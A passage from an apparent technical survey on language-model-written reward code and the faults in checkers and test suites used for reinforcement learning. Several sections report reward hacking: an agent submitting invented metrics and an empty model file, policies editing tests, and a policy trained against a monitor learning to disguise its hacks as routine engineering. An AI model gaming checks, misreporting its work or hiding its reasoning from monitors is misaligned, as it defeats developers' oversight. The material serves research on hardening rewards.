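Asking the judge to go through the rules one by one within a single call made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set of rules matched its separate verdicts, and its rate of contradictions on conversations it had not seen fell from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped. An automated procedure added explicit statements of which rules take priority and where exceptions apply, and the two best versions resolved contradictions in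 18% and 21% of the conversations while introducing new ones in 4%.

Liao and colleagues report that published alignment methods mostly judge rules individually, citing Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* among others. A developer without the budget to do that for every criterion can use separate calls for the essential items and the pitfalls, where excusing a fault does the most harm, and group the optional items into a single call. Separate calls have a small drawback when the judge is related to the policy. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time, possibly because a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away.

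## Having a language model write the reward code

A rubric still needs a judge to read every rollout. A language model can instead write a program that computes the reward. The model only has to write the program once, and the program can then score millions of rollouts with almost no compute. A developer can also read the program, test it and correct a single line.

Researchers developed the procedure in simulated robotics, where reward functions were already short programs that people found hard to write. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

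### Rewards for simulated robots

The obvious reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet is 1 if the door is open and 0 if not. An untrained policy almost never opens the door, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore write a *dense* reward, which also gives credit for progress, such as moving the gripper towards the handle.

In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write code for dense rewards from a sentence stating the goal and a compact description of the environment as Python classes. They ran each program and returned any error message to GPT-4 until the code worked, which cut the share of broken programs from 10% to nearly zero. They then used a standard algorithm to train a policy on the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies did about as well as policies trained on experts' rewards, or better, even though the team had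 tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards.

Reward code can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing. After each training cycle, a person watched videos of the policy and described what was wrong in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revised the code. When a four-legged robot was supposed to lie down, for example, the person had to specify which way up its body should be. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, though the gains were smaller when the first draft of the code was poor.

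Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, replaces the person with a number. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the policy can observe. Any existing reward code is left out.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns a total and the value of every component.
3. The system trains one policy on each function that runs.
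4. A fixed *fitness measure*, supplied with the task, scores each policy. For the cabinet, it checks whether the door has opened past a set distance. For a running robot, it measures forward progress.
5. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with figures showing how the fitness and each component changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

One search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so a task could use up to 400 reward functions.

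The training figures in the last step matter because a fitness score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. The prompt tells GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to scale down any component that is much larger than the others. If a component barely changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it, because training cannot improve it as written. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the fitness score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

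In one of Eureka's examples, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first draft of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster. Eureka keeps a reward function if the policy trained with it scores well, even if some of its lines don't make sense.

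Across 29 tasks and 10 simulated robots, Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Writing 16 drafts and then 16 revisions gave better results than writing 32 first drafts.

Eureka selected reward functions using the same fitness measure that was used to score these results, so the results show how well Eureka raises that measure. For a humanoid robot, the measure was running speed. Ma and colleagues also produced a version in which a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback, and showed 20 people videos of the gaits from both versions. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by the comments, although it was slower.

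### Cheaper and wider searches

Eureka could train a policy on every draft of the reward code because training was fast on its simulated tasks. One search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Later systems tried to reduce the number of training runs or make better use of each one.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that can reject a revised reward function without first training a policy on it. CARD trains a policy on the first draft, saves the policy's successful and failed attempts, and scores them with each revised function. If the successes don't generally earn more than the failures, CARD reports the mismatch to the language model. It compares average reward per step because a success often ends the episode early, so a long failure could collect more reward in total.

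CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka, and its rewards matched or beat the experts' on 10 of 12 tasks. A third round of revision made results considerably worse on two tasks, so more feedback does not always help. The ranking check covers only behaviour that earlier policies have shown, and a policy trained on the new reward may behave differently.

Eureka builds only on the best reward function from the previous round, so it can discard a mediocre draft that needed one more change. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every function in a tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to choose which function to develop next, weighing how well a branch has scored against how little the search has explored it. The language model can then alter the function's structure, adjust its weights, borrow from a high-scoring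 function, reason from the branch's history, or try something unlike the existing functions.

Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 reward functions per task and scored the results so that 0 matches training on the fitness measure itself and 1 matches the expert's reward. The last column recalculates their averages without the cabinet task:

| Search | Model writing the code | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
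|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the expert's reward barely helped there, achieving 0.11 against 0.04 for the fitness measure alone. Dividing by that small gap turns RF-Agent's 0.79 into a score of nearly 11. If that task is excluded, tree search still helps, but mostly when the model writing the code is weak. Tree search also doesn't reduce the number of training runs, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

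Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, looks for doubtful code before spending effort on tuning it. His system, CoUR, splits the reward into terms, such as speed and stability, and has the model write several versions of each. It then calculates

uncertainty = 1 − max(similarity of text, similarity of meaning)

and has the model rewrite the terms whose versions disagree most. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try, then tunes the numbers in each term separately. On 20 two-handed tasks, CoUR reached a success rate of 65.6%, against 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for experts' rewards. The uncertainty step saved about 20% of training iterations. But agreement between drafts is weak evidence that they are right, since a model that makes the same mistake in every version will get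 a low uncertainty score.

All these systems need somebody to define success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) drop that requirement in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the machine and the goal. Language models then write both the reward functions and the metrics that rank the resulting policies. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that automated reward design has high variance and that the average candidate fails, so a developer needs several runs to find a good one.

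That finding makes choosing between candidate rewards as important as writing them. In LEARN-Opt, a language model derives both the reward and the metric from the same description, so a misinterpretation of the goal can affect both and go unnoticed.

### Checkers, unit tests and instruction checks

Reward code for language models, by contrast, usually computes verifiable rewards for tasks that a pretrained policy often gets right on some attempts, so the reward can be 1 or 0. The difficulty is recognising a right answer in all the forms it can take.

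An *answer checker* finds the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored one. *Unit tests* run the policy's program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A model can easily invent inputs but may get the expected outputs wrong, so it is safer to get those by running a trusted solution on the same inputs. An *instruction check* tests requirements such as "use exactly three bullet points and don't mention the price" by counting bullets and searching for words.

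Training a policy on every draft would take a lot of compute here. One 80-step run in *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 72 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, trying 80 drafts, as in one Eureka search, would take 5,760 GPU-hours. It takes less compute to run each draft on a collection of responses whose correct verdicts are known, much as CARD uses saved attempts.

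### A numeric checker and its revision

Suppose the rice question from the first section now asks the policy to put its result on a single line beginning "Answer:". The stored answer is still 1/2. A model asked for a checker might write this:

```python
import re
from fractions import Fraction

def compute_numeric_match(prompt, response, reference):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", response)
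    if not numbers:
        return 0.0
    return float(Fraction(numbers[-1]) == Fraction(reference))
```

The function takes the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. Using fractions instead of text means that 0.5 equals 1/2. The developer runs it on six labelled responses:

| Response | Correct reward | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Answer: 0.5` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
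| `Answer: 1/2` | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| `Answer: 0.5`, then a line saying "This serves all 4 people" | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| `Answer: 2` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `Answer: 0.25 or 0.5` | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| "Each person gets 0.5 cups", with no answer line | 0 | **1** | 0 |

The first version misgrades four of the six responses. It reads 1/2 as two numbers, 1 and 2, and keeps the 2. In the third response, it extracts the number of people instead of the answer. It also accepts a guess that lists two answers if the right one comes last, and it doesn't check for the required format.

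The developer returns these four cases to the model with the correct rewards. Useful feedback also states the rule behind them: read only the answer line, allow fractions and units, and reject a line with more than one number. The model keeps the two imports and rewrites the function:

```python
def compute_numeric_match(prompt, response, reference):
    finals = re.findall(r"^Answer:(.*)$", response, re.MULTILINE)
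    if len(finals) != 1:
        return 0.0
    match = re.fullmatch(
        r"\s*(-?\d+(?:/\d+|\.\d+)?)[A-Za-z ]*", finals[0]
    )
    if match is None:
        return 0.0
    return float(Fraction(match.group(1)) == Fraction(reference))
```

This version grades all six responses correctly, but it wrongly accepts "0.5 litres", because it allows any words after the number, and it crashes on "1/0". None of the six responses tests for either fault. The developer therefore needs a second set of labelled responses that the model never sees while revising. Otherwise, the final score will mostly show that the model can fix the cases it was given.

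### An agent that collects graders as it goes

RLAR (Reinforcement Learning from Agent Rewards) automates choosing the grader as well as writing the code. Its tool library starts with one general reward model. For each training prompt, an agent running on GPT-5 decides whether the library holds a suitable tool. If not, the agent adds one. It can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, download it and write the code to run it. Or it can propose up to five checking methods, choose one and write it as a Python function like the one above.

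Feng and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. These are the average scores across their tests:

| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One general reward model (Skywork, Llama version) | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Rewards chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
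| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR beats the GPT-5 judge by only 1.8 and 1.3 points. But GPT-5 also graded the conversation test and part of the translation tests, which probably helped the policies trained on its scores. RLAR also used fewer tokens than the GPT-5 judge, 23.7 million compared with about 120 million, and a quarter of the GPU time.

The clearest difference came from answer formats. The GSM8K arithmetic problems required the answer after four hash marks, while another mathematics set required it in a box. With each of three trained reward models, the Qwen policy learned to use the box everywhere, and its GSM8K score fell to zero under strict marking. With RLAR it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.3% it reached with rewards chosen by people. However, much of the improvement may be in formatting. Qwen scored only 32% on these easy problems before training, probably because it often left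 out the hash marks.

The agent wrote 118 scripts, and 112 of them ran, meaning they accepted one made-up example and returned a number without an error. A script that gave every response a 1 would also pass this test.

It is also unclear how much the scripts contributed. Feng and colleagues found that performance in mathematics and programming dropped when they stopped the agent from writing code. Yet in their usage figures, 96.4% of calls went to reward models, even though about half of the training prompts were mathematics or programming. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the usage figures come from a different mixture of prompts.

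The evidence for choosing among existing graders is more direct. In a separate test, the agent had to choose a reward model for each of 400 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones. When GPT-5.1 made the choice, the selected model favoured the good response 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a random choice. But the agent relies partly on the reward models' documentation, and Feng and colleagues warn that a misleading description could lead it to choose a bad grader.

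### What the model must not write

Each system takes something from outside that the model writing the reward cannot change:

| System | What selects or corrects the code | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | Error messages and comments on videos | A person's judgement |
| Eureka and RF-Agent | Scores of trained policies | The task's fitness measure |
| CARD | Saved attempts and training results | The simulator's record of success |
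| CoUR | Agreement between drafts and trials in simulation | The simulator and its task metric |
| LEARN-Opt | Metrics written by a model | The written description of the task |
| RLAR | A check that the script runs, then the agent's choice | Reference answers, some written by GPT-5 |

The outside measure matters more as the search gets wider. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 512 reward functions per task in their harder experiments. With that many attempts, a bad function is more likely to score well, either because the fitness measure is flawed or because a single training run happened to turn out unusually well. To account for luck, Eureka trains five new policies on the winning function before reporting its score. Repeating the runs doesn't help with a flawed measure, because every run uses the same one.

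For model-written checkers, the equivalent safeguard is a set of answers or tests from a trusted source that isn't used to write the checker or to choose between drafts. The model that writes the checker shouldn't be able to edit this set, and a developer who repeatedly chooses drafts by their score on it will need a new set.

Sometimes the outside measure is too resource-intensive to use at every step. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses this in a related problem, training a model to propose improvements to language models. A second model predicts how much improvement each proposal would bring, and the prediction serves as the reward. The system occasionally tests selected proposals in real experiments and uses the results to recalibrate the predictor.

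## Faults in model-written reward code

The revised rice checker still accepted "0.5 litres" and crashed on "1/0". Small bugs like these turn up in any program, but a training run is unusually likely to expose them. Even a short run can draw 40,000 rollouts, which gives the policy many chances to find a bug and earn reward for it. People make nearly all of the same mistakes as models, and several of the best-measured cases are test suites that people wrote.

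### Parsers that reward the format

Suppose the policy has to book a meeting by writing a tool call in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A model might write this check:

```python
def reward(response):
    call = extract_json(response)
    return float("tool" in call and "date" in call)
```

A reward function for booking meetings is faulty if it rewards any tool call that has the two required fields, even one that books the wrong day. The reward climbs towards 1 early in training because the policy only has to learn the layout, but the share of meetings booked correctly hardly changes. Comparing the tool's name and every value with what the task requires fixes this fault.

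Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, tool calls and small programs, and ran them on invented responses alongside strict versions. The faulty checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses. Ray designed those responses to hit the bugs, so the rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice. The more useful result is how much each added check helped with tool calls:

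| Checks in force | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| … and the tool's name is right | 74.8% |
| … and the values are right | 37.4% |
| … and there are no extra fields | 24.8% |
| … and no field appears twice | 12.4% |
| … and the response is nothing but the JSON object | 0% |

For arithmetic, most of the improvement came from requiring a marked final answer, which cut the rate from 83% to 23%. Ray also ran a simple search program to collect reward from the faulty arithmetic checker. By the end, the program's responses earned an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of them.

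Agents can exploit the same fault on larger tasks. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to train a classifier and report its performance. The submission checker checked for three numbers and a model file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, then submitted plausible invented numbers and an empty file. Only a separate calculation on hidden data exposed this.

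A verifier that passes part of a response to a judge needs to control what the judge receives. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a training run in which the policy filled a text field with increasingly complex code until the judge inside the verifier wrongly approved it. Adding a general style check stopped this.

### Checks that reject correct answers

An algebra question has the roots 2 and 3, and the reward code compares text:

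```python
return float(answer == "x = 2 or x = 3")
```

Rule-based answer checkers can reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference, so a policy that writes "x = 3 or x = 2" gets no reward when the reference is "x = 2 or x = 3". According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematical answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept between 35% and 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Acceptance rates also depend on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct but differently written answers.

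When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, the reward in training levels off below what a careful person would award, and the policy's answers drift towards one notation. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. They also cite a comparison in which fixing the wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The fix here is to parse the roots and compare them as a set. Where answers vary too much for that, a small language model can recheck the ones the rules reject. In one study this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

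Loosening a check can also make it accept wrong answers. One audited checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. Such a tolerance is fine for a measured length but not for a count.

Human-written tests also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified pairs real software bugs with tests from the same projects, and 93 Python developers screened it before its release. OpenAI still retired it in February 2026, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the tasks that models had failed. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since it includes tasks that models passed.

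### Test suites with gaps

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, describe a number puzzle whose tests covered only the inputs 3 and 7. The answer to both is 1. During training, the policy came up with a rule that amounts to this:

```python
if is_power_of_two(a + 1):    # 3, 7, 15, 31, ...
    return 1                  # right for 3 and 7, but 15 gives 5
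```

In such a case, the training reward rises but the score on fresh inputs does not. To fix this, Lu and colleagues run all the passing programs in a group on five new inputs. If the programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so a repair model adds a test and runs a trusted solution to get the expected output. On 32 tasks with only two or three tests each, this cut the share of wrong but rewarded rollouts from 22.3% to 2.1%. A mistake that every program shares produces no disagreement, so the system also checks unanimous outputs against the task description.

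The tests in widely used collections often have gaps. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches, and at least one passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training collection. For competition-style problems, *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong and that 46% of those that pass the CodeContests tests are too slow.

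The damage to training may be smaller than these figures suggest. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training runs that differed only in their tests. Each run used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP set. Five runs used MBPP's original tests for the reward, about three per task, and the other five used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main hypothesis and the size of difference that would count before collecting data.

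The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on 292 held-out tasks scored with the larger test sets, runs trained on the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind runs trained on the larger sets. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well within the registered margin of 1.5 points.

The sparse tests rewarded some incorrect code. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded rollouts that failed the larger, "hardened" test sets and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the new tests, invalid inputs or time limits. For two other small models, the shares confirmed wrong were 45.4% and 62.8%.

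The damage was probably limited because the policy had no shortcut to learn. The untrained model already made these mistakes, and their share of the reward did not grow during training. On the task where one error persisted most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the studies they survey, where errors that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse and other errors do limited or gradual harm. Zhang's models were small and the training runs were short, so a stronger policy might still find something to exploit in the same tests.

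Zhang also found a way to locate the gaps that takes little compute. Before training, the model writes 16 programs for each task, and the developer counts how many pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Ranking the tasks by this count closely matched where false rewards later appeared (a rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false rewards.

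### Errors and timeouts that return a default score

Model-written code often wraps a risky step in a handler so that nothing crashes:

```python
try:
    return run_tests(program, timeout=5)
except Exception:
    return 0.5    # result unknown
```

Reward code that returns a seemingly neutral default of 0.5 when a test run breaks can teach the policy to break test runs. GRPO compares each rollout's score with the rest of the group, so if the other seven rollouts fail and get 0, the one that broke the test run gets the same large advantage as a lone correct answer would. The symptoms are a growing number of exceptions and many rewards of exactly 0.5.

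If a grader returns 0 whenever it fails to finish, as in Thaman's benchmark, an agent gains nothing by crashing the grader or exhausting its memory. But a correct rollout may also score 0 if an overloaded machine makes it time out. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, a detector re-ran programs in a clean sandbox, and any program it flagged lost its reward. Valid but slow programs hit the time limit, and the penalty fell on more than ten times as many valid solutions as actual hacks.

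A better error handler records why the run failed. It assigns a reward of 0 if the policy's program caused the error, and retries the grading if the grading machine failed. If the same rollout keeps breaking the grader, assigning 0 is safer than retrying again, because the rollout's output may be the cause.

Reward code should sometimes give full reward when a program crashes. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write tests that expose a faulty program, and counts a runtime error or timeout in that program as a success. The rule works because a correct program must first run the same test without error and give the expected output. Without that condition, an input that crashes every program would earn full reward.

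### Sign and scale mistakes

A small mistake in reward code can reverse the sign of the reward. For example, if the code returns the share of tests that failed instead of the share that passed, the reward rises as accuracy falls. This is easy to catch by scoring a known good answer and a known bad one, since the good answer will score lower, but it does great damage if nobody checks. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which reversing a rubric cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving out criteria lowered it gradually.

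Scale mistakes are harder to see:

```python
return exact_match(answer) + judge_rating(answer)    # 0 or 1, plus 1 to 10
```

If the reward is a rating plus 1 point for correctness, a correct answer rated 5 gets 6 points, while a wrong but polished one rated 8 gets 8. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct this imbalance, because it scales both terms equally. Dividing the rating by 10 before adding it gives 1.5 and 0.8, which puts the correct answer ahead. Logging each term separately reveals the problem by showing that nearly all of the variation in the total comes from the rating.

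In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lee, Subramanian and colleagues had GPT-5 write reward code for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand behind a package, keep both hands on it and push it to a target. The reward for moving the package outweighed the reward for hand contact, so the robot leaned on the package with its torso. It reached the target every time, but scored only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 when GPT-4.1 watched the videos and rated how well it had followed the instruction.

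Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, also uses a model that watches the videos. It noticed the weak hand contact and made the reward for progress depend on it:

```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward_reward = forward_progress * both_hands
```

Pushing without both hands now earns nothing for progress, however large that term is. After further revisions, the rating reached 0.68.

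The same mismatch appeared across four humanoid tasks. Rewards from Eureka, which revises its code from numbers alone, led to a success rate of 0.52 and a rating of 0.47. RDA's rewards led to a lower success rate, 0.42, but a higher rating, 0.70. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, Eureka scored 0.87 on both measures, so the problem seems to grow with the complexity of the instruction. The ratings may have favored RDA somewhat, because RDA selects rewards using one OpenAI model's view of the videos and another OpenAI model gave the final ratings.

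### Files and settings that the policy can change

In many coding tasks, the policy edits a whole repository, and the reward code then runs the tests inside it:

```python
apply(policy_edits, repository)
return float(run_tests(repository) == "passed")
```

The repository also contains the tests, their settings and the helper files that compare results. If the policy can edit those, it can change what "passed" means. A safer version starts from a fresh copy:

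```python
clean = copy_of(original_repository)
apply(source_edits_only(policy_edits), clean)
install(trusted_tests, clean, read_only=True)
return float(run_tests(clean) == "passed")
```

Warning signs include edits to files not mentioned in the task, runs marked as successful when no tests ran, and a sudden rise in the pass rate on the hardest tasks.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect on 256 repositories with eight kinds of weakness, such as editable tests and readable answer files. They built these from CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding released in September 2026. Before reinforcement learning, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned from 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, so its hacking rate is not a natural one. The table shows how often rollouts earned reward for wrong code over 160 steps, and how many of 120 held-out tasks the trained policy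 could truly solve in eight attempts:

| Response to the weaknesses | Rewarded hacks in training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove each task once a detector flags it | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training, one task at a time | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copying each fix to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, copying each fix to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

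Removing tasks did badly because the detector had removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55. Task-by-task repair before training fixed only nine repositories because the untrained policy had not yet found most of the weaknesses. The gap between the last two rows is less certain because each condition seems to have been run only once.

Each repair had to leave the task description and existing tests intact, block the hack, and still accept known good solutions. The last condition was needed because a test that rejects everything also blocks the hack. The timing of repairs also mattered. When Lu and colleagues began repairs on a policy that already hacked, hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on held-out tasks with the old weaknesses.

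Simple protections also help with stronger models. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks involving data, logs and code. They took an illegitimate shortcut in 6.5% of runs on average, ranging from none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then restricted file access, protected the evaluation files, made parsing stricter, verified each step and randomised intermediate outputs. The shortcut rate fell to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter evaluation boundaries contributed most, followed by restricted file access. However, Thaman did no training, and a policy that trains on the protected tasks for thousands of steps has far more chances to find the remaining loopholes. On harder versions of the original tasks, every model took more shortcuts, including the two Claude models that had taken none.

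A policy can exploit some weaknesses without editing anything, because it already has access to the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that a badly prepared repository can still contain its later history, including the fix that the policy is supposed to write. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Xiaomi's model, describes a less obvious leak, in which building a project with the correct patch applied can leave behind files that reveal the solution. The remedy is to delete the later history, build from the unpatched code and cut off network access. Xiaomi's adversarial screening then found many more routes that its clean-up procedures had missed.

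Reward code that can be cheated in one way often seems to be open to others. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, when asked to cheat, succeeded on 22% of 1,860 agent tasks, often in several ways on the same task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates attacks and repairs for this reason. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0% while honest solutions kept passing. On the more varied tasks of Terminal Bench, it fell only from 50% to 39%.

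### Reward code that reads private reasoning

Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and a training program often stores both in one string. A grader may then receive more than it should:

```python
return judge(task, rollout.text)            # reasoning and answer
return judge(task, rollout.final_answer)    # answer only
```

With the first line, a parser may pick up a number the policy considered and then dropped. More seriously, the policy gets rewarded for reasoning that looks good to the grader. Developers read the reasoning to learn what a policy is doing, and training on it can make it misleading.

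In one run, Lu and colleagues deliberately trained the policy against a monitor. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model read the policy's entire output, and any rollout it flagged as a hack received zero reward. The penalty did not reduce hacking, which occurred at a rate of 39.6% with it and 36.9% without it. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. The policy had begun to describe its shortcuts as routine engineering. For example, it said it was "preheating" a cache when it loaded stored answers. Among rollouts that passed the tests, the share whose code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. In the repair runs, which put no pressure on the reasoning, that share stayed above 99.9%.

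When reward code reads the reasoning as well as the answer, the fault is hard to notice from the reward curve, because fewer flags look like better behaviour. A direct check is to change the reasoning, keep the answer the same and see whether the reward changes. The fix is to separate the reasoning from the answer before any reward code runs, and to give zero reward when the separator is missing instead of passing the whole string to the reward code.

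Hiding the reasoning from the monitor makes some judgements harder. When Lu and colleagues removed reasoning and comments, hacking dropped to 0.25%, but the monitor wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. It penalised about 86 valid solutions for each real hack it caught.

### One model writing the task, tests and solution

A model asked to produce complete training tasks might write this:

```python
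# Task: round each price to the nearest pound, with halves rounded up.
def solution(price):
    return round(price)                  # Python rounds 2.5 to 2

assert program(2.5) == solution(2.5)     # so the right answer, 3, fails
```

Model-written reward code can run without errors and accept its own reference solution, yet still contradict the task's instruction. For example, Python's `round` sends halves to the nearest even number. If the instruction calls for a different rule, reward code that uses `round` rejects a policy that follows the instruction and rewards one that makes the same mistake as the code's author. A sign of this fault is that strong models keep failing the same test with the same answer. The test may still be correct, though, since Zhang found that separate training runs sometimes shared one mistaken convention, which looked just like a broken test.

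Rajan's attempt to repair weak test suites shows that a language model can easily approve another model's mistakes, or its own. A language model wrote new tests for 11 weak tasks, and a language-model judge decided whether each test would catch the known bad patch. The judge declared 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, one worked, six failed on the correct solution and one could not run properly. One of the six required a function to decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them. The judge reasoned correctly about what each test was meant to check but did not detect the errors in the faulty tests.

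Rajan then ran every new test on the project's own fix before showing the test to the judge. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. With this filter and repeated attempts, the system repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. The filter works because the project's developers wrote the fix. If the model had also written the fix, as in the rounding example, tests based on the same misunderstanding would have passed.

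Model-written reward code, like any model-written checker, needs something from a trusted outside source, such as a developer's fix or a few expected outputs worked out by hand. Adding a second model helps less than it might seem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

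## Adding shaping terms to the reward

Reward code can measure the right thing and still be hard to learn from, so developers often add shaping terms to guide the policy or to discourage behavior the main reward does not penalize.

One reason to add shaping terms is that rewards can be sparse. If an agent searches for documents and all eight rollouts end in a wrong answer, GRPO gets no signal, even if one rollout found the right document and the others found nothing. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Fan, 2026) adds a term for how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the reference answer. Compared with rewarding the final answer alone, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.03 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.80 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

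Other terms discourage unwanted habits. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that before further training, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote more than 4,000 tokens in 85.6% of its answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents also waste tool calls by repeating actions that achieve nothing. In *DeLoop* (2026), 15.0% of runs had loops with a penalty on each looping action, compared with 47.3% with a single reward for the whole episode. The per-action penalty works better probably because it applies to the wasted step itself.

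Shaping terms can make up a large share of the reward. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists 2.0 points for a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and up to 1.7 for tags, layout and the presence of a number. For programming, passing all the tests earns 1.0 point and the other terms are worth up to 2.1, so a well laid out program that fails the tests can score higher than a badly laid out one that passes.

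### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

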